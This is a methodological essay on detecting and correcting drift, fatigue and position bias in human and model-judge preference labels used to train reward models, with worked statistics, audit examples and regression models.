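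| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

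People flagged the fewest tweets when both questions shared a screen, which fits the idea that a combined form lets raters skip part of the work. But the tweets had no agreed correct labels, so we can't tell whether the extra flags were accurate when the questions were on separate screens. People may have caught problems they would otherwise have missed, or the separate question may have prompted them to find problems that weren't there.

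The order of the questions mattered too. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice flagged offensive language 4.6 percentage points less often on the second pass than others did on the first. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the second pass came after up to 50 earlier judgments, but getting used to offensive tweets would have the same effect.

A project that splits its judgments into separate checks should therefore rotate the order of the checks from rater to rater, so that the hardest one doesn't always come last. It should also expect to label fewer pairs. If a single choice takes 40 seconds and three checks take 30 seconds each, the same budget covers fewer than half as many pairs.

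### Giving part of the work to a model judge

Raters can also work shorter sessions if a language model compares some of the pairs. When each pair goes to the model in a separate request, neither fatigue nor earlier pairs can affect the result, but the order of the two responses within the pair still matters.

Mikhailov and colleagues had twelve model judges compare about 2,200 pairs in both orders. On average, a judge chose the first slot both times in 15.0 percent of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2 percent, so position decided the winner in nearly a fifth of comparisons. Another 16 percent of verdicts changed between a preference and a tie after the swap, and only 64.8 percent stayed the same.

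| Judge | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of twelve judges | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The models varied widely around the average. The smallest heavily favored the response in the first slot, while GPT-5 slightly favored the second. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no overall preference for either slot, yet more than a fifth of its verdicts changed with the order. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. A developer can check by running every pair in both orders.

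Repeating a request in the same order reduces random variation but not position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the majority verdict of all 50 with 95 percent probability. If the same response were on the left in all 11 requests, any position bias would affect every verdict in the same direction, and the vote would not remove it.

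Yagubyan also reports that, for one model, the first response won the majority in 21 of the 29 pairs. This is uncertain evidence of position bias, because Yagubyan describes the order as random in each trial but also says that response A came first. If A was the same response throughout and appeared in both positions, it may have won because it was better.

Grading several items in one request brings back sequence effects. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* gave four older models sets of search results to grade in a single request. The sets ended with the same moderately relevant documents but began with either excellent or worthless ones. With four documents in each half, all the models tended to grade the later documents lower after excellent ones than after worthless ones, as Scholer, Kelly and colleagues' human assessors did. With eight in each half, LLaMa2-70B did the opposite. A developer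 can avoid the problem by sending one pair per request, but must then repeat the instructions each time.

Recent models also show order effects when they have to combine many items. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts at once and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The correct label always applied to 55 percent of the texts, and only the order of the texts varied. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. Models usually did best when the texts with the majority label came first, and instructions to consider every text did not reliably help.

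Counting labels is a different task from choosing between two responses. The result matters most for a developer who asks a model to read hundreds of answers from two chatbots and pick the better chatbot. In a long request, an item's position can affect the model's judgment as much as the hour of the session affects a person's, even though the model doesn't get tired.

Splitting the judgment doesn't clearly help model judges either. Mikhailov and colleagues compared one request covering all five criteria with a separate request for each. When judges had to give a written reason with each verdict, they agreed less with people if the criteria were split. Without written reasons, splitting made almost no difference.

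It would be sensible to have the model judge every pair in both orders, keep the verdicts that stay the same, and send the remaining pairs to human raters. Raters would get about 70 of 200 pairs with the average judge in the table, and about 25 with Claude Sonnet 4. At 40 seconds a pair, their session would drop from over two hours to between 17 and 47 minutes, or somewhat longer because the remaining pairs are harder.

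But a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. The best judge in the study matched human labels 68.8 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 66.0 percent from always guessing the most common label. A majority vote did no better than the best single judge. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69 percent of the time. Judges also chose the longer response more often than people did, which swapping the order doesn't correct.

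The raters' queue now consists mostly of close calls, so balancing which side each response appears on matters more than before. With a position term of 0.2, moving a response from the worse side to the better one raises its chance of winning by 10 points if the pair is evenly matched, but by only about 4 points if the gap is 2. The project should also mix in a random sample of the pairs that the model seemed to have settled. This gives raters some clear cases to keep their standard steady, and it shows how often they disagree with the model's stable verdicts.

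Raters should not see the model's label before they give their own. *Annotation Sensitivity* warns that people who review suggested labels may rely on them too much. If they do, the model's label anchors their judgment of every pair in the queue.

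## Detecting and adjusting for drift in collected labels

A rotated schedule spreads tired raters' judgments evenly over the pairs but leaves them in the dataset. After collection, a team can still check whether raters' judgments changed during their sessions and try to correct for the change, but only if it kept the necessary records while the raters were working.

### What to log

| Record for every label | Why an analyst needs it |
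|---|---|
| A code for the rater | To compare her late labels with her own early ones |
| The side of each response | To measure position bias |
| The pair's place in her queue, and any pairs she skipped | To see what she judged just before, and whether she avoided hard pairs |
| When the pair opened and when she submitted her choice | To tell a long look at a pair from a pause between pairs |
| The start and end of each break | To tell four unbroken hours from four hours with a lunch in the middle |
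| The version of the guidelines and the form | To tell new rules from new habits |

A project should also keep every rater's original label. If it stores only a majority verdict for each pair, nobody can later work out which raters changed.

An analyst who has only the labels' dates can still look for sudden changes in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing these with the dates of guideline updates, new model versions and new vendor policies. But without rater codes, she can't tell whether the same people began to judge differently or the vendor sent different people. Other checks require planning before labeling starts. Ghafouri and colleagues say a dataset needs, among other things, repeated items across sessions and a randomized order before anyone can test whether its labels reflect stable preferences.

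### Gold items

A gold item needs an answer that nobody would dispute, and most preference pairs don't have one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using pairs in which the better response is highly certain. But if that response is both more accurate and better written, a rater who has stopped checking facts will still choose it, so the gold set should include some pairs in which the better-written response contains a false claim.

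Raters may also recognize gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers flag gold questions when a small pool is reused, and the golden-questions paper adds that annotators can collude. A rater who is careful only with the items she recognizes can still get a perfect score on the gold items.

The 2021 paper also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels, or about 14 for 200 pairs. That rule is for estimating a rater's overall quality, and it gives too few items to detect a change during the session. With seven gold items in each half, a rater whose accuracy has fallen from 95 to 80 percent still gets all seven in the second half right about one time in five. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the person whose accuracy dipped in the second half of the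 session passed 8 of 10 attention checks.

### Hidden repeats and swapped repeats

Hidden repeats need no agreed answer, so a project can use ordinary pairs, including close ones. But a rater may remember her first choice, which makes her look more consistent than she is. A rater who always picks the response on the left, regardless of quality, will also match her first choice every time a pair comes back in the same order.

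Showing a pair again with the sides swapped exposes a labeler's habit of always picking the same side, because she will then pick the other response every time. It doesn't expose a habit of picking the longer response, because she will pick that response whichever side it is on.

Swapped repeats are also a poor way to find a slight position bias. Suppose a rater chooses the left response 60 percent of the time when two responses are equally good. She will choose the same response twice in 52 percent of unchanged repeats and 48 percent of swapped ones. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 2,450 repeats of each kind. Counting her left choices would reveal the same bias in about 190 ordinary labels on evenly matched pairs.

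### Speed, runs and agreement

Response times are most useful for finding labels that nobody could have given carefully. A rater who submits a choice 20 seconds after opening an 800-word pair would have had to read 40 words a second to read it all. Long times are harder to interpret because the rater may have been checking a source or taking a break, and a gradual speedup could come from fatigue or practice.

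If the software randomizes sides, a long run of left-hand choices can indicate that a rater has stopped reading, but some long runs occur by chance. A careful rater choosing between randomly placed responses will pick the same side at least eight times in a row in about half of all 200-pair sessions, and at least twelve times in a row in about one session in 20. A rater who always picks the longer response produces no unusual runs, because the longer response appears on a random side each time.

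Comparing agreement between raters early and late in the session can reveal fatigue that makes each rater more erratic, but not drift that all of them share. In the simple model's example of an accurate response against a polished one, 60 percent of rested raters and 43 percent of tired raters choose the accurate one. The majority switches sides, but the chance that two raters agree barely changes, from 52 percent when both are rested to 51 percent when both are tired. Hata and colleagues found that crowd workers' quality was very stable over time, but they used the majority decision to approximate the correct answer, so their method would miss a change that most workers went through together.

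Tracking what raters choose is a better way to detect drift than tracking their agreement. If pairs are in random order and the longer response wins 55 percent of them in the first hour and 62 percent in the fourth, the raters' criteria have probably shifted, even if agreement is unchanged.

### A worked audit

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied whether readers find the phrase "rather than" annoying in research papers, and checked their own annotations for drift. Two of them, A1 and A2, each judged 1,000 uses of the phrase, one at a time and without seeing the source. Most uses came from 2026 papers and some from 2019 papers. The annotators labeled them in two batches on different days, each in a separate random order. Later in each batch, the team showed each annotator 40 of the early items again without announcing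 the repeats.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses marked annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses marked annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The repeats show no clear drift. Most labels that changed moved between "legitimate" and "unsure", and changes into and out of "annoying" were few.

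A2's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between the two days but was flat within each batch. Across successive fifths of the queue, A2 marked 5, 6, 8, 6 and 9 percent of items annoying. A logistic regression on position put the odds of an "annoying" label 2.5 times higher at the end of the queue than at the start (p = 0.07), which could be misread as A2 slowly becoming more irritable.

The hidden repeats were very unlikely to catch this jump. Each repeated item came back within its own batch, so both labels fell on the same side of the jump. The label was also rare, and a rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels among 80 repeats. The team used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction and can reach significance only with at least six changes, all in one direction.

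The jump could be chance, since a difference as large as that between about 14 of 250 uses and 40 of 400 would arise by luck roughly one time in 20. If it is real, its cause is unclear. The team had analyzed the first batch before the annotators labeled the second, which may have made them more alert to the phrase. A1 reported becoming more annoyed as the work went on, but A1's rate for 2026 uses didn't rise between the two batches. In a later set of different papers, A1's rate for 2026 uses was higher, at 17.9 percent, and A2's was lower, at 5.0 percent.

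Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that when items are labeled in random order, drift raises or lowers the rate for all sources alike, so comparisons between sources are safer than the rates themselves. This protection is weaker across batches because the second batch contained a larger share of 2026 uses. The team recomputed its results within each batch because its analysis of the first might have influenced the labels in the second. The main result held, since neither annotator marked any 2019 use as annoying in the first batch, but one association between sentence structure and A1's annoyance appeared only in the second batch.

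These were judgments of single items, so a general change in strictness could affect them in ways it wouldn't affect a choice between two responses. A preference project could run the same audit on how often labelers choose the left response, the longer response or the newer model. It could also check whether its ranking of models stays the same when it uses only the early labels.

### How many repeats it takes

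Suppose raters repeat their own choices 80 percent of the time in the first half of their sessions and 75 percent in the second. If all the pairs had the same quality gap, the drop would mean they had lost about a seventh of their discrimination. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a project needs about 1,090 repeats in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance threshold.

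No single rater can supply 2,180 repeats, because at 40 seconds a pair, the second showings alone would take her 24 hours. A project on the scale of Zamaraeva and colleagues' audit might collect 80 repeats, split evenly between the two halves, but it could then reliably detect only a drop from 80 to about 50 percent.

A project therefore usually has to estimate average drift across raters. Fifty people could supply the 2,180 repeats in about half an hour each, but the total should be somewhat larger because one person's repeats are not fully independent. The average over 50 people is a poor estimate of any one person's drift, and it can be zero if half improve while the others tire.

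### A regression with time and side

Ordinary labels also contain information about drift, and the project has already paid for them. Suppose raters compare a new model with an old one. An analyst can fit this logistic model to all the choices:

log-odds of choosing the new model = m + p × s + c × t + q × (s × t) + u

Here s is 1 if the new model's response is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and t is the number of hours since the session began. The new model's lead starts at m and changes by c per hour, while the position bias starts at p and changes by q per hour. The last term, u, is a random effect for the rater's personal leaning towards one model. The fit assumes that these leanings scatter around zero, and it pulls a rater's estimate towards zero if she has given only a few labels.

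With invented values of 0.8 for m, 0.2 for p, −0.1 for c and 0.05 for q, an average rater chooses the new model this often:

| Time | New model on the left | New model on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 73% | 65% |
| After four hours | 69% | 50% |

If the labels are spread evenly over the four hours and the sides are balanced, an analysis without the side and time terms gives the new model a lead of about 0.59. The full regression recovers the lead of 0.8 that raters would have given it at the start.

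A negative c could mean that raters have become worse at telling the responses apart or that they have come to like the old model's style. To separate these causes, the analyst can replace m with each pair's quality gap, estimated from other people's labels, and let that gap interact with time. If discrimination is falling, clear wins for either model become less clear, whereas a change in taste moves all pairs towards the old model.

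The regression also needs terms for the day and the guideline version, as the audit above shows. Without them, a jump between two days can look like a slope. Each rater should also have a separate slope for time, since some improve during a session while others decline.

The adjusted lead of 0.8 is the lead at the start of the session, which may be the wrong reference. A rater's first few choices can be her worst if she is still learning the task. The analyst could instead estimate the lead at, say, 20 minutes, when the rater has had some practice but is unlikely to be tired yet.

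### Random order and the two clocks

The regression can attribute a change to time only if late pairs resemble early ones. If every rater saw the easy pairs first, the new model's lead would shrink over the session even if nobody tired, and no statistical adjustment could separate this effect from fatigue. Giving each rater a separate random order solves this unless raters can skip pairs, because they may then leave the hard ones until last.

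Random order doesn't separate fatigue from learning, because both still grow with every label. If they offset each other, c will be close to zero.

Breaks can help separate fatigue from learning, since a rest should relieve some fatigue without erasing what a rater has learned. The analyst can track both the number of labels a rater has given since joining the project and the time since her last break. If her discrimination falls from 1.0 to 0.9 during the morning and is 1.1 after lunch, she has probably been both learning and tiring. The project should set the break times, because raters who choose their own breaks will tend to stop when they are already doing badly.

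### Down-weight, relabel or discard

Late labels that are merely noisier still contain some information. If a discrimination factor k multiplies the quality gap, the information that one label gives about the gap is

k² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of choosing the first response. For a close pair, a label given at half the normal discrimination is therefore worth about a quarter of a rested one. One new label from a rested rater would add as much as four more from tired raters.

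These values can serve as weights when training a reward model, but weighting alone doesn't fully correct the scores. In the simple model's example, where half the labels had a k of 0.5, the fitted gap was 0.59 instead of the true 0.8. Giving those labels a quarter of the weight of the others raises the gap only to 0.72. Putting each label's k into the formula gives the correct 0.8, if the analyst has estimated k well.

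If tired raters use different criteria, neither method is enough, because the late labels still introduce bias. Relabeling is better in that case. A project can start by having rested raters relabel a random sample of pairs from early and late in the sessions. The early pairs provide a baseline, because some choices will change by chance. If 20 percent of the early choices change and 30 percent of the late ones do, the 10-point difference is the concern.

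Discarding labels is appropriate when a rater can't have based them on the responses, for example because she gave them faster than anyone could read, or when she followed the wrong guidelines. Finding where a rater's work changed also helps. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, one person's accuracy collapsed after about 120 images, so a filter based on the whole session would either lose the good early labels or keep the bad later ones.

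*A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) also warns against using a single accuracy score for each worker. In some sets of tasks, a worker's accuracy differed from her overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Small or unusually hard sets could explain some of these differences. But for two workers with over 50,000 records each, accuracy in one set was moderately correlated with accuracy in the next, so the variation wasn't purely random.

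### The case against discarding

A filtering rule that seems neutral can remove more labels from the most careful raters. Suppose a project deletes every label given after the second hour. A rater who finishes 200 pairs in an hour and a half loses nothing, while one who takes three hours because she looks up the facts loses a third of her labels.

Deleting labels that conflict with the majority mostly removes hard items. Chew and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to 3,814 labels from a task in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The table shows the error rate their estimates imply when one source of difficulty is one standard deviation worse than average and the others are average.

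| Condition | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything average | | 18% |
| Harder item | 0.74 | 32% |
| Less accurate annotator | 0.30 | 23% |
| Worse trial (a separate occasion of judging) | 0.22 | 22% |

Items accounted for about four fifths of the variance the model assigned to these three sources. Four annotators are too few to estimate precisely how much people differ. The model also has no term for time on task, so the variation between trials can't be attributed to fatigue.

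The result also depends on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues instead counted labels as errors if the annotators themselves later rejected them, differences between items almost disappeared and differences between annotators became large. A filter based on self-consistency would therefore remove different labels than a filter based on consensus. Removing inconsistent raters can also change majority verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with harm ratings.

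Some inconsistency is worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses response A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on. Deleting the other 25 percent of her choices would make that preference look certain.

Discarding labels can also unbalance a balanced design. In the schedule for four raters, each pair gets two labels with the new model on the left and two with it on the right. Dropping the last quarter of the session leaves each pair with two labels for one position and one for the other. With the invented values used there, dropping that quarter would raise the fitted gap only from 0.61 to 0.69, still below the true value of 0.8.

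### Does adjustment improve a trained model?

The closest evidence comes from tasks with correct answers. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (2019) describes a statistical model that lets a worker's attention change over time, while the earlier methods it discusses assume constant quality. The model jointly estimates the correct answers, each worker's quality, and the number of tasks that suits each worker. On three real datasets and one partly simulated one, its combined labels were more accurate than those from competing methods. More accurate labels should help a model trained on them, but these accuracy results don't show that.

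*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested a system that chose which simulated annotator should label each item, using past accuracy, mood and fatigue. On five datasets, including wine quality and handwritten digits, accounting for mood and fatigue reduced annotator errors and made the trained models slightly more accurate. Mortágua had set fatigue to lower the annotators' performance by 2 or 4 percent, so the experiment shows what a project could gain if fatigue works as she assumed and the system has accurate information about who is tired.

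Neither work trained a reward model on adjusted preference labels. A direct test would train four reward models: one on the raw labels, one with terms for side and time, one on early labels only, and one on a random sample as small as the early set, to control for dataset size. It would then compare each model's predictions with new choices from other, rested raters, because choices held back from the original sessions would contain the same drift.
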